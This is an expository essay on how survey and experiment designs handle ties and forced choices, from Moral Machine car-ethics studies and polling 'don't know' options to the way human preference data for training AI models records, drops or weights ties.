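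In Study 3, 993 Americans read descriptions of two cars and chose which one to allow on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, while the other's also depended on personal characteristics such as age, sex and status, and 89.9% chose the first. This was also a forced choice, and the second option combined several preferences. Someone who wanted cars to favor children but not executives had to accept both preferences or neither, so the result can't show what people think about age alone.

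### Which objections reach the experiment

The Moral Machine team replied in the same issue of *Nature*. In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) accept that the way researchers measure these preferences can affect the results, but they also raise several objections. Some concern whether the third answer changed what people said in Study 1, and others concern only what Study 1 implies about the Moral Machine.

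Their broadest objection is that the two projects measured different things. Bigman and Gray asked about one general policy at a time, whereas the Moral Machine showed particular crashes in which several priorities competed. Someone might endorse equal treatment in principle and still choose to save a child when shown a picture of one. This is a good reason not to assume 97.9% of Moral Machine visitors wanted the sexes treated equally. But neither this objection nor the differences between the two projects' participants and statistics affect the comparison within Study 1, where both groups answered the same policy questions.

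The team also argue that visitors who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it. If millions had done so, the weight for age would have fallen to the bottom of the list. This is a fair defence of the Moral Machine, and it exposes a limit of Study 1, whose forced question about sex mentioned no traffic lights or swerving and so gave raters nothing else to go on. That may be why 87.7% of them chose women, while the Moral Machine's weight for sex, which was smaller than its weight for age, implies that women survived less than 75% of the time. Bigman and Gray say that their forced results closely match the Moral Machine's, but for sex they match only in direction, not in size. Study 1 therefore probably overstates how much forced choice inflated the Moral Machine's preference for women.

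The objection that does apply to Study 1 is about the wording of the third answer. Only the first two answers contain the word "kill". Awad and colleagues point out that one could describe the third answer's policy as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse. Random assignment shows that adding the third answer made the difference, but it can't separate the effect of offering equality from the effect of offering a more pleasant sentence. It also can't isolate the effect of social desirability, since some raters may choose equality because it is the respectable thing to say.

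Bigman and Gray had anticipated the problem. In Study 2, they gave 843 Americans a third answer that did mention killing: the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for ignoring sex was still 92.6%, with 88.8% for fitness and 84.7% for status. Only on lawfulness did a majority, 53.1%, want the car to discriminate, by sparing people who obeyed the law. (Breaking the law differs from the other features in that people can be responsible for it.)

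Under the new wording, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, which the Moral Machine team see as evidence for their objection. The wording may well have mattered, but the studies did not randomise it. Study 1 used British and American raters from the survey platform Prolific, and Study 2 used Americans from Mechanical Turk three months later, so some of the fall could come from asking different people. On sex, more than nine in ten chose equality under either wording, so there is little difference to explain. On age, support fell from 77.3% to 61.1%, which makes the size of the majority doubtful.

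### What the sliders showed

The reply also presented new evidence from optional questions that visitors could answer after the 13 dilemmas. These included nine sliders, one for each dimension. The age slider ran from a baby to an elderly person, and a visitor who wanted equal treatment could put it in the middle. Unlike Bigman and Gray's third answer, the midpoint had no wording that could make it sound attractive.

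The 585,531 people who adjusted at least one slider still favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. For sex, fitness, swerving and passengers, the most common position was the middle. Awad and colleagues think this confirms the Moral Machine's results, which showed only weak preferences on those four dimensions. They report a clear gap only on social status, where visitors saved executives over homeless people in the dilemmas but mostly asked for equal treatment on the slider. They accept that these visitors would probably be unhappy if a car acted on the preference shown by their choices in the dilemmas.

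The slider data also have problems. Respondents had chosen to visit the site and then to answer extra questions. They had also just made 13 forced choices, which the site used to set each slider's starting position. A visitor who had ignored age but happened to save the younger group both times could have found the age slider already set towards saving the young.

The team responds that over 99% of users moved at least one slider, but that condition is easy to meet with nine sliders. The number of users who moved any particular slider ranged from 190,862 to 581,496, so about two-thirds of users left the least-used one at its starting position. The team also found the same pattern among the users who moved each slider, but this check excludes anyone who wanted equality and left the slider in the middle, where it started.

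It isn't clear what a slider position means. The reply says users could show how important each dimension *should* be, but the 2018 paper describes the same feature as a way to edit a summary of their choices and report how important they thought each dimension had been in them. Someone who left the age slider near the baby may have been describing their own choices rather than what they wanted cars to do.

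Starting positions based on earlier answers would tend to pull the sliders towards those answers. The sliders are therefore weaker support for the Moral Machine's result on age, but the gap on status is more convincing because it appeared despite the pull.

The two teams disagree less than their exchange suggests. The slider results and Bigman and Gray's surveys both suggest that people favour equal treatment on sex, fitness and status. The remaining dispute is over age, where forced choice may have exaggerated a preference that many people do hold.

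### What "equally" tells a car to do

A car can't follow an instruction to treat two people equally if it has to kill one of them. Philosophers have recently taken up this problem. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) agree that the Moral Machine measured forced preferences, but they think "treat equally" was too vague a replacement. (Bigman is the same Bigman who ran the 2020 studies.)

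They suggest that people want impartiality, in a sense they take from the philosopher Bernard Gert. A choice is impartial with respect to sex if sex has no influence on it. Impartiality only rules out using sex to decide, so a car also needs a rule for what to do. It could choose at random, stay on course, or alternate between sparing men and sparing women from one crash to the next. If a woman is in the car's path and swerving would kill a man, staying on course kills the woman. That is impartial because the car would have done the same to a man in its path, but it doesn't give the two people an equal chance of surviving.

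On this account, raters who choose the third answer may firmly prefer a policy that the forced question left out, rather than being indifferent or undecided. Recording their answer as a tie between women and men is better than recording a vote for women, but it still omits their instruction that sex shouldn't count.

Paulo and colleagues tested the idea by asking 102 people questions about age, sex and status. Each question came in three versions, each with a different impartial rule as the third answer, and every rule explicitly mentioned the killing. The table compares the results with those of Bigman and Gray's first two studies.

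| Third answer | Raters | Chose it for sex | Chose it for age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat their lives equally | 1,223 | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering personal features | 843 | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Follow a stated rule (random choice, staying on course or alternating) | 102 | 89.5% | 41.2% |

People prefer to treat the sexes equally under every wording. The preference for impartiality about age shrinks as the third answer becomes more explicit, until most people would rather save the young. When the choice was between a doctor and a homeless person, which tests status, 73.5% chose an impartial rule. The samples differ, and the last one is small, so the table can't show how much of the decline is due to wording. Paulo and colleagues also caution that the figures for age are hard to compare.

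Acceptance also depended on the rule. Averaged over the three questions, 76% accepted staying on course, 67% random choice and 61% alternating. A survey that offered only a coin flip would have missed some people who wanted impartiality but disliked leaving a death to chance. Earlier studies had found that people prefer randomised decisions to deliberate ones, and Paulo and colleagues suggest that people liked chance because it was impartial.

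### Eighteen million choices in one formula

These disputes matter more because people have built on forced answers. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, turned Moral Machine data into a working decision procedure, using 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each.

The procedure describes each outcome x by a list of numbers, such as how many elderly women it involves and whether they are crossing legally. It then fits a set of weights β to each voter's choices, using the formula

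P(voter chooses x over z) = Φ(β · (x − z))

β · (x − z) is the difference between the two outcomes' scores. Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns that difference into a probability, much as the Bradley–Terry formula does. Next, the procedure averages the weights of all 1.3 million voters. When a car faces a dilemma, it scores each possible outcome with the average weights and picks the one with the highest score. The averaging happens in advance because a car about to crash has no time to run a separate model for each voter.

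That last step turns small preferences into absolute ones. When two outcomes differ only in whether a woman or a man survives, the car saves the woman every time if the average weights are even slightly higher for women. The result is the same whether the voters leaned towards women by 53 to 47 or by 90 to 10. The Moral Machine team could call the preferences on sex and fitness weak, but a weak preference has the same effect as a strong one when nothing else separates the outcomes.

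People who want equal treatment can't outvote the rest in such a system. A voter who gives sex no weight adds a zero to the average, which shrinks the difference between women and men but never reverses it. If 979 voters in 1,000 gave sex no weight and the other 21 favoured women, the car would still save the woman every time. So besides a better survey question, the system has to leave sex out, as Bigman and Gray propose when they say that cars can value people equally by ignoring such features or failing to detect them.

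The procedure also can't learn the impartial rule that Paulo and colleagues' raters liked best. It describes each outcome by the characters, whether they are passengers and whether they are crossing legally, but not by whether the car stays on course. It therefore models a visitor who never let the car swerve as having odd and inconsistent views about the characters.

Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that some visitors were poorly informed or answered carelessly, but believe that "much of this noise cancels out" when the system combines voters. That is reasonable for careless clicks, but the answers of people who want equality and have to pick a side wouldn't cancel out, since Study 1 suggests that nearly nine in ten of them would pick women.

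Their accuracy test couldn't have detected this. They checked whether the averaged weights picked the same winner as a slower vote among the individual models, and the two agreed in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. Both methods start from the same forced answers and would share any bias in them.

The researchers present the system as a proof of concept, for use only when every technical way of avoiding the crash has failed and the law doesn't settle the matter. Some of them also helped apply the approach to food donations in Pittsburgh. The voters there were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and others with a stake in the outcome, and many of them answered up to 100 comparisons.

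Averaging voters' preferences can underrepresent a minority even when the survey records everyone's views perfectly. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) analyses a simple case with two groups that weigh the features differently, where the members of each group agree among themselves. When the two groups disagree, the smaller one gets its way less often than its share of the population. By the paper's formula, a 30% minority wins 26% of the disputes if the groups agree on half of all dilemmas, and 13% if they agree on one in six.

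### Scoring language models against forced answers

The Moral Machine's weights have also become a standard for judging language models. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) presented thousands of Moral Machine dilemmas to 75 model configurations and calculated nine weights for each. It measured alignment as the distance between a model's weights and those of the human visitors. This distance fell by about 21% for each tenfold increase in model size.

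Takemoto describes this distance as alignment with human preferences. But the human weights come from forced choices. A model that gave social status no weight would therefore score worse on that dimension than one that favoured executives over homeless people as much as the visitors did. When the visitors used the sliders, they mostly indicated that status should not count.

Like people, language models can look more partial than they are when they are forced to choose. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) revisited an experiment in which models had to choose between, for example, saving ten lives in the United States and ten in Nigeria. The main findings didn't replicate once indifference was an allowed answer. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports tests in which 24 language models could answer "equal preference" or "depends". These answers made up at least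 48% of each model's responses, and nearly all of the responses for some models. By contrast, the models that answered the kidney questions rarely chose to flip the coin.

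## Experiments that let people decline to choose

Adding a third answer changed the results of both the kidney survey and the self-driving car survey, but neither study could show why people chose it. If enough people use a tie option to avoid thinking, the option replaces one measurement bias with another. Economists, pollsters and market researchers have run experiments on this problem, including one in which people's answers affected what they took home.

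### Gift cards from fifty menus

The economist Gerasimou asked people to choose among six pairs of £10 gift cards for local shops, cafes and restaurants. Each person saw all 50 possible menus of two, three or four pairs and could tick more than one pair per menu. One group of 138 had to tick at least one pair on every menu. Another group of 135 could also postpone the decision by ticking nothing.

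At the end, the software drew one menu at random for each subject, who received some cash and a pair of gift cards from that menu.

| What the subject had ticked | What happened if that menu came up | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the pairs | The subject took one of the ticked pairs | £2.40 |
| Some of the pairs | The subject switched to an unticked pair | £1.20 |
| Every pair | The experimenter drew a pair at random | £2.40 |
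| Nothing | The subject took any pair | £2.10 |

Someone who is indifferent between the pairs loses nothing by ticking them all. Someone who has a favourite risks getting a worse pair by ticking them all. Someone who can't compare the pairs has a reason to tick nothing and pay 30p for more time.

The incentives are weak, though. An indifferent person loses nothing by ticking only one pair, and someone who can't compare the pairs might tick them all and leave the choice to chance. Postponing costs 30p only if that menu comes up, or about half a penny on average.

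The menus with two pairs come closest to an ordinary A-or-B question.

| Answer on two-pair menus | Had to tick something | Could tick nothing |
|---|---|---|
| One pair | 84% | 75% |
| Both pairs | 16% | 14% |
| Neither | – | 12% |

When subjects could tick nothing, a quarter of their answers expressed no strict preference, even though the question was only about gift cards. If the two groups were otherwise alike, requiring a tick would have turned about three-quarters of the postponed decisions into a tick for a single pair and the rest into ticks for both. So an instrument that offers "both are fine" but not "I can't decide" may still record a strict preference for most people who can't decide.

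On menus with three pairs, subjects who had to tick something ticked exactly two pairs in 47% of their answers. Some of these answers probably weren't ties, because subjects who ticked two pairs chose between them later, so they could tick their second favourite and still choose their favourite. Gerasimou accepts that the rules allow this.

### Finding the preferences behind the choices

Gerasimou then looked for the ranking that best explained each subject's choices. The score is the smallest number of choices that a researcher would have to delete for the rest to fit a single ranking, with or without ties. Suppose someone picks coffee over books, books over groceries, and groceries over coffee. No ranking fits all three choices, but deleting any one makes the other two fit, so the score is 1.

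The 2022 version of the paper covers only the group that had to tick something. Subjects averaged a score of 10.8 out of 50, while none of 10,000 simulated subjects who ticked at random scored below 25. Of the 138 subjects, 100 (72%) scored 15 or less, which Gerasimou counted as a good fit. For 83 of those 100, the best ranking included at least one tie.

The cut-off is generous, since a subject could contradict the ranking on 15 of the 50 menus and still count as rational. Only 47 subjects scored 5 or less, and five had a perfect score. The 2022 analysis also assumed that everyone could compare every pair of gift cards, so it couldn't distinguish indifference from an inability to compare.

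The published version, *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2026), covers both groups and adds two models of people who can't compare every option. In the first, a person ticks every option that no other option beats. In the second, a person ticks only options that are at least as good as all the rest, and postpones the choice if there are none. About 55% of subjects fitted one of the three models well. Complete preferences, with or without ties, best explained the choices of 33%, and incomplete preferences those of 22%.

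Someone who ticks both coffee and books may be indifferent between them or unable to compare them, and their choices from other menus can help to show which. If they find coffee and books equally good, they must prefer anything that beats coffee to books as well. A subject who picks groceries over coffee but ticks both groceries and books breaks this rule, which suggests that they can't compare coffee and books. This is the small improvement argument again, with groceries as the improvement on coffee.

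The group that was allowed to tick nothing also chose more consistently. On the menus where they didn't postpone, 13% of them were perfectly consistent, compared with 4% of the other group. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues had already found such a gap in an experiment where subjects could choose only one item (*Choice, deferral, and consistency*, 2022).

Gerasimou concludes that forcing people to choose makes their choices less consistent. But of the 17 perfectly consistent subjects in the group that could postpone, 14 had done so at least once. Only 3 of the 66 who never postponed were perfectly consistent, about the same rate as in the group that had to choose. The option may have improved the data mainly by letting people skip the menus on which they would have contradicted themselves.

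### "Don't know" in opinion polls

Many polling organisations leave "don't know" off their policy questions, following the advice of the psychologist Jon Krosnick and colleagues. Their 2002 analysis of in-person and telephone interviews from around 1990 found that offering "don't know" reduced the number of usable answers without improving the rest. They concluded that the option encourages satisficing, which means giving a just-good-enough answer to avoid the effort of forming or reporting an opinion. On this view, the option loses real opinions instead of filtering out people who have none.

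Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested this advice online with 4,810 American adults. They asked everyone whether they supported or opposed eight policies, and let a randomly chosen half answer "don't know". That half gave no opinion 15% of the time. The other half could skip any question, but skipped only 10 of 19,240. A skip button therefore doesn't work as a substitute for "don't know".

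How often people chose "don't know" depended on the topic. On the estate tax, 38.5% of those who had the option used it, compared with about 6% to 13% on most other questions. One respondent who said "don't know" about the estate tax, and then had to answer the same question without that option, wrote to the researchers that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

Offering "don't know" moved support an average of one percentage point away from an even split, which could easily be chance. This small shift fits Krosnick's view, because people who have opinions but choose "don't know" to save effort should lean much like everyone else.

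But the option had larger effects among people who knew little about politics. Without it, those who got at most one of five factual questions right were almost evenly split over keeping the estate tax. With it, 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax. This group's measured support also shifted by 7 points on abortion and 6 on an infrastructure bill. Both shifts reversed whether the least informed looked more or less supportive than the best informed. The best-informed respondents' answers barely changed on any of these questions.

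Elkjær and Wlezien think that forced answers from people without opinions are partly random, which pulls a poorly informed group's results towards 50–50. The pattern didn't appear on capital gains tax, border security or vaccine mandates, and none of the individual shifts would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing eight questions. If Elkjær and Wlezien are right, random answers may not change which side is ahead, but they make the poorly informed group look more divided than it is, so the question lacks measurement invariance.

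In the kidney pilot, by contrast, the undecided raters tended to favor the same patients as the other raters, perhaps because they used small differences between the patients to break ties. Someone who doesn't know what the estate tax is has no such differences to use when answering a question about it.

People who could say "don't know" were also more confident in the opinions they gave. Elkjær and Wlezien see this as support for their account over Krosnick's. The result shows that unsure people used the option, but some of them may still have had a weak opinion to report.

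### Opting out of products, trains and candidates

Surveys about products and transport often let people reject both options. In *Does fare communication format matter?* (Wallimann, Sticher and Weibel, 2026), 1,082 Swiss passengers chose between two versions of a journey they had recently made, or said that they wouldn't have taken public transport if those had been the only options. Passengers who would have been equally happy with either version still had to pick one, because the opt-out only let them reject both.

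Whether a survey needs an opt-out depends on its purpose. Campbell and Erdem (2018) note that researchers generally recommend one, because predictions of demand can go wrong if people would choose neither option in practice. Forced choice may be enough for learning only how people trade one feature against another, such as travel time against price. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021) reviewed ways to make hypothetical choices more realistic, including reminders that people can opt out, and found that the methods generally helped, though results varied.

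Political scientists face a similar choice when they use conjoint analysis, the method behind the Moral Machine's weights. Ganter (2021), in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, points out that researchers use it both to describe what people prefer and to estimate how a feature affects an option's chances of being chosen. These can differ when people are free to abstain. Miller and Ziegler (2024), in *Preferential abstention in conjoint experiments*, show that letting people abstain can change the size of a feature's effect and even reverse its direction. They also repeated an earlier study of how people choose news stories, randomly giving some participants the option to abstain.

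Suppose two candidates differ only in that one supports building a stadium. Sixty voters mildly favour the stadium, and forty strongly oppose it. If everyone is forced to choose, the pro-stadium candidate wins 60–40. If voting is optional and 40 of the mild supporters stay at home, that candidate loses 20–40. The forced-choice result correctly describes the balance of opinion, but it would mislead anyone predicting the election.

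### Equal views, unequal votes

A tie option can reduce a group's influence if its members use it more readily than others do. Elkjær and Wlezien found that the least informed respondents said "don't know" more than 20% of the time, about twice as often as the best informed. They found similar but weaker differences by education, income and gender. Discarding these answers would leave the least informed group, which makes up 18% of respondents, with about 17% of the recorded opinions. The loss would probably be larger on a question like the estate tax.

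The danger is greater when groups differ in how readily they decline but not in how strongly they feel. Suppose 100 people in one town value option A half a point above B, and 100 in another town value B half a point above A. In McElfresh and colleagues' Min-δ model, a threshold λ controls how readily people answer "tie". If λ is 0 in the first town and 2 in the second, people in the first town will answer "tie" 31% of the time, and people in the second 77%.

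If the analyst discards the ties, A wins by about 57 votes to 36, although the towns are the same size and their residents feel equally strongly. Counting each tie as half a vote for each option reduces A's share from 61% to 55%. Forced choice would produce an even split if undecided people drew again between A and B in proportion to their preferences, but A would again get 55% if they picked at random.

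So forced choice can be fairer to a cautious group than a tie option, depending on how undecided people answer when they have to choose. A survey that always forces a choice can't reveal this. A developer could find out by randomly giving some raters a tie option and comparing the results group by group.

### When forcing an answer makes sense

Letting people declare a tie gives them three options instead of two, which raises the maximum information per answer from one bit to 1.58 bits. Defenders of forced choice say that it gets more information out of each question, which is true if the researcher would otherwise throw the ties away.

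In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) asked people to compare policies for allocating hospital beds during the COVID-19 pandemic and let them answer "indifferent". Their program treated that answer as evidence that the person valued the two policies almost equally. Suppose one policy saves ten more lives, and the other narrows the gap in survival rates between two groups by five points. An answer of "indifferent" shows that the person values one point about as much as two lives, while a vote for the first policy shows only that they value ten lives more than five points.

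Ahrenshop and Kosmidis (2026) argue that forced choice between political options is statistically inefficient, and that having people rank several options at once can estimate the same effects more precisely.

Forced choice more plausibly reveals weak preferences, as it did in the kidney pilot. A weak preference is useful when someone has to choose and a mistake would do little harm, as with two nearly identical summaries of an article.

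Forcing an answer can also prevent evasion. The political scientist Adam Berinsky found in 2004 that "don't know" let people avoid giving socially unacceptable answers about racial integration, which biased the results. A developer asking about prejudice might therefore want to omit "don't know", though people forced to choose can still lie.

Practice may help too. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found some evidence that people who had to choose learned what they liked during the experiment, without receiving new information. The gap in consistency between them and the people who could postpone choosing seemed to shrink. An undecided rater may therefore need to answer more questions rather than have the option to postpone them.

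These arguments are strongest when raters know enough to have a view and even a weak view is enough to base the decision on. They are weaker when raters would have to guess, especially if some groups guess more than others.

Market researchers have a format that keeps the advantages of both designs. In *Dual Response in Conjoint Analysis*, Hung, Liu and colleagues first made people choose a product and then asked whether they would buy it. People considered their budgets only when answering the second question, so the two answers separated what they liked from what they could afford. Hung, Liu and Brazell (2026) report in *A Comparison of Alternative Price Specifications in Conjoint Analysis* that this made the estimates 30% more efficient and corrected prices that their market simulations had set too high.

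A survey about kidney allocation could ask which patient has the stronger claim, and then whether the difference should decide who gets the kidney. A rater who would otherwise have flipped a coin could then report a slight preference without asking anyone to act on it.

### What to call a tie

The wording of a third answer affects both who chooses it and what an analyst can conclude from it.

| Wording | What it records | Who else might choose it |
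|---|---|---|
| "They are equal" | A judgement that neither option is better | People who see a difference but think it shouldn't count |
| "I cannot decide" | Indecision, without the reason | People who could decide with more effort |
| "Either is acceptable" | Willingness to accept both options | People who prefer one but would be content with the other |
| "Flip a coin" | A wish to leave the decision to chance | People who want to avoid responsibility |

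The response "They are equal" is the easiest to count as half a vote for each option, because it is a claim about their value. "I cannot decide" makes no such claim, so counting it as a tie would train the model to treat the options as equally good when the rater may have had no idea.

An "either is acceptable" option works well when the aim is to find something that nobody minds. In the vote on trees and a playground, Basel and Cora could have accepted both. The trees would then have won by three votes to two, and nobody would have been worse off than with the playground. But if Basel slightly preferred the playground and accepted both out of politeness, the ballot would look the same and would not show his preference.

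The response "flip a coin" names a procedure, so it suits decisions where people might seriously want to give the options equal chances. Choosing it is poor evidence that they can't compare the options. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney designed an experiment to find out why people sometimes mix between options instead of sticking to one. Most of the mixing fitted models in which choice has a random element, and incomplete preferences explained only a small part of it.

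The meaning of an answer also depends on which other answers are offered. *Scale sensitive response behavior* repeats a 1997 summary by Krosnick and Leandre Fabrigar of reasons other than ignorance for choosing "don't know". People with neutral or mixed views may choose it because the question has no neutral answer, and others because they don't understand the question. Similarly, if the only third answer is "equal", people who know nothing about either option may choose that.

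Offering "equal" and "cannot decide" as separate answers would reduce confusion between the two. The researcher could check an answer of "equal" by making one option slightly better and asking again.

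## What raters of AI answers are allowed to say, and who the raters are

Developers of AI models rarely offer raters separate options for "equal" and "cannot decide". Many let raters avoid picking a winner, but they often discard those ratings before training. The remaining labels also depend on which AI answer appeared first on the screen, the developer's instructions, and who the raters were.

### Five sets of response options

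*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early Anthropic dataset in which people chatted with a model and compared its replies. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website of the same name where visitors compare anonymous chatbots. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) reused two more datasets, MultiPref and Nvidia's HelpSteer2, and the last two rows of the table follow its descriptions of them.

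| Dataset | What raters could answer | Could they record a tie? | What happened to ties | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | Which reply is better (or more harmful), and how strongly | No, but they could mark the weakest preference | Researchers left out the weakest preferences | US workers from Mechanical Turk, plus freelancers from Upwork |
| InstructGPT | A ranking of four to nine answers | Yes | Researchers dropped them before training | About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI |
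| Chatbot Arena | A is better, B is better, tie, both are bad | Yes | The public log of votes keeps them | Unpaid visitors |
| HelpSteer2 | Separate scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity | Yes, by giving equal scores | Depends on how a developer turns scores into comparisons | Three to five skilled annotators per pair |
| MultiPref | Which answer is better overall, and on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness | Yes | Halpern and colleagues excluded them | Two crowdworkers and two subject experts per pair |

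At each turn, Anthropic's raters saw two replies and had to choose one so that the conversation could continue from it. They also marked how strongly they preferred it, on the scale without a midpoint that Lambert describes. Bai and colleagues then left out every comparison where the rater had marked the weakest preference, and weighted the rest equally.

This filter works like a tie option added afterwards. It removes many forced answers from raters who saw almost no difference, but it also removes real slight preferences, and it misses undecided raters who mark anything stronger than the weakest preference. It probably matters most for the harmlessness data, where raters tried to provoke the model and then had to pick the *more harmful* reply, even if both were perfectly safe.

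### Ties that raters record and developers drop

Ouyang and colleagues encouraged their contractors to mark ties when two answers seemed about equally good, but dropped those ties before training InstructGPT's reward model. A ranking of four answers therefore yields six training comparisons if it has no ties, but only four if a contractor ties two answers at the top and two at the bottom. A screenshot of the interface shows five ranks, from best to worst. If contractors had the same five ranks for nine answers, at least 4 of the 36 comparisons had to be ties.

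InstructGPT's interface let raters mark answers as equally good, but the reward model learned only from strict preferences. Christiano and colleagues' earlier experiments with video clips kept the "equally good" answers and counted each one as half a vote for each clip.

Dropping ties is more awkward for Halpern and colleagues, because they aim to preserve disagreement. Developers who have several raters' votes on a pair usually keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues instead train a small group of reward models so that the share of models favouring an answer matches the share of raters who favour it. But their theory assumes that every rater strictly prefers one of any two different answers, and they excluded tied annotations when they tested the method on MultiPref.

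Suppose one of MultiPref's four raters prefers answer A to answer B and the other three see no difference. A has 100% support if the researchers drop the three tied votes, and 62.5% if they count each tie as half a vote for each answer. It isn't clear whether they removed individual tied votes or whole comparisons. They may have removed whole comparisons, because they report vote shares only in quarters, and removing one tied vote from a comparison would leave three votes, which could produce thirds. In that case, the data would exclude this pair and the evidence that most of its raters saw no difference.

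### When both answers are bad

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type in a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote. If they can't choose, they can press "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting until they can choose, much as some of Gerasimou's subjects could postpone picking a gift card.

In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. In over a third of them, the rater didn't pick a winner: 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad".

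The "both are bad" button lets voters report one of the reasons for indecision in the kidney study, that neither option is good enough. But a voter who thinks A is poor and B is terrible may also press it despite preferring A. A developer who treats that vote as a tie loses the preference.

Voters' use of the "both are bad" button also changes over time. Chen and colleagues looked at pairs of models whose versions never changed, so any trend in the votes had to come from the voters, their questions or the website. Within each pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.7 percentage points a month. The share rose between 2023 and 2024 in all 14 pairs that had enough votes in both years for a direct comparison, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

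People rejected both answers more often, but the share of ties didn't change. When voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, and this rate stayed flat in 2024. It had fallen in the first months of data, starting in May 2023, which cover few votes and few models.

Chen and colleagues conclude that voters came to expect more as AI improved. Returning voters became 1.9 points harsher each month, and first-time voters in 2024 were harsher than those in 2023. This increase in harshness persisted after the researchers controlled for the language and difficulty of the questions. However, they identify voters by network address, so one "voter" may be several people sharing a connection, and they infer rising expectations by ruling out other causes rather than measuring expectations directly.

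Whatever the cause, a developer who combines votes from different years would be mixing different standards. To correct for this, Chen and colleagues propose continuing to collect votes on some unchanged pairs and subtracting any trend that appears in them. When they subtracted the trend estimated from other models' pairs, the average rise for a model fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

This is good evidence for asking people to compare answers instead of asking whether an answer is acceptable, but not for forcing them to pick a winner, since Chatbot Arena's comparisons remained stable when raters could choose a tie.

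### Scores and choices from the same people

People may also give one verdict when they score two options separately and another when they choose between them. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, collected both kinds of answer from 14,239 people in seven countries. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, had to choose one from each pair, and rated both from 1 to 7. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international.

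On average, people favoured safety, government and international rules whether they were choosing or rating. But only the ratings could show that even the less popular features averaged above the midpoint of the scale.

Chinese respondents rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did. Lundgren and Tallberg attribute this to differences in how people in different countries use a rating scale. They therefore use the forced choices, which remove this difference, as their main measure.

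Average ratings and choices can agree even if many respondents rate one proposal higher and then choose the other. Some respondents must also have given both proposals in a pair the same rating and then had to choose one. The survey's data could also show how they chose, which matters more for forced choice. If their choices split evenly across features, forcing them only added noise, but if they leaned towards safety, for example, forced choice turned equal ratings into a preference for safety.

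OpenAI's data for InstructGPT would allow the same test, because contractors rated each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7 before ranking the answers. Researchers could check how often contractors gave two answers the same score but ranked one above the other.

Developers who turn scores into comparisons have to decide which score to use. HelpSteer2's raters scored five qualities, but Halpern and colleagues built their comparisons from helpfulness alone. If a rater found two answers equally helpful but would choose the shorter one, the helpfulness scores would be tied, even though the rater would state a preference if asked directly which answer is better.

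### The advantage of coming first

Respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey chose the first proposal 55.8% of the time. Since the survey assigned the proposals' features at random, neither proposal was better on average, and the share should have been 50%.

One simple explanation is that people sometimes chose the first proposal automatically. If they did so in 11.6% of answers, and position didn't affect the rest, the first proposal would get 11.6% plus half of the remaining 88.4%, or 55.8%. At that rate, if 60% of the people who compare two proposals prefer A, it would get about 65% of the vote when it came first and 53% when it came second, so a survey that always put A first would overstate its support and one that always put it second would understate it.

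Randomising the order gives an average of about 59%, close to the true 60%. Lundgren and Tallberg say the order effect leaves their estimates unbiased because every feature appeared equally often in both positions. That balance stops the effect from favouring one side, but if some answers were automatic, they would still pull every result slightly towards an even split.

Randomising the order does not correct individual labels. Half of the automatic answers would still match the person's preference by chance, and the other half, nearly 6% of all labels, would be wrong. In a survey, these errors largely offset each other. In data for training AI, most pairs get only one or a few labels, and nobody can tell which ones are wrong. Asking the same person again with the order reversed would help to find them, but it requires a second answer.

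People with no real preference are presumably the most likely to pick whatever comes first. If so, a tie option would reduce the order effect by giving them another choice. The survey had no tie option, so it can't show whether this would work.

The order of the *questions* mattered too. Respondents answered questions about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, in random order. On average, they favored rules written by governments over rules written by technology firms by about 3 percentage points, but the gap was 4 points wider on the second topic than on the first, and 3 points wider on the third. The average therefore conceals that people had little or no preference for government rules on whichever topic they saw first.

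### Who does the rating

Anthropic invited workers in the United States who held Mechanical Turk's "master" qualification. Bai and colleagues also tried workers from other countries, but found considerably lower quality in spot checks, which they say were not systematic. Early on, about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers decided whom to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, because they expected good writers to be good judges too. They didn't select workers for agreeing with them, and in a later check of about 320 comparisons, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

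OpenAI selected raters partly for agreement with its researchers. Ouyang and colleagues gave applicants a screening test that compared their rankings and their judgements of sensitive content with the researchers' own, and loosely applied a cut-off of around 75% agreement. The law prevented the researchers from hiring by demographic group, so they also asked applicants which cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech for.

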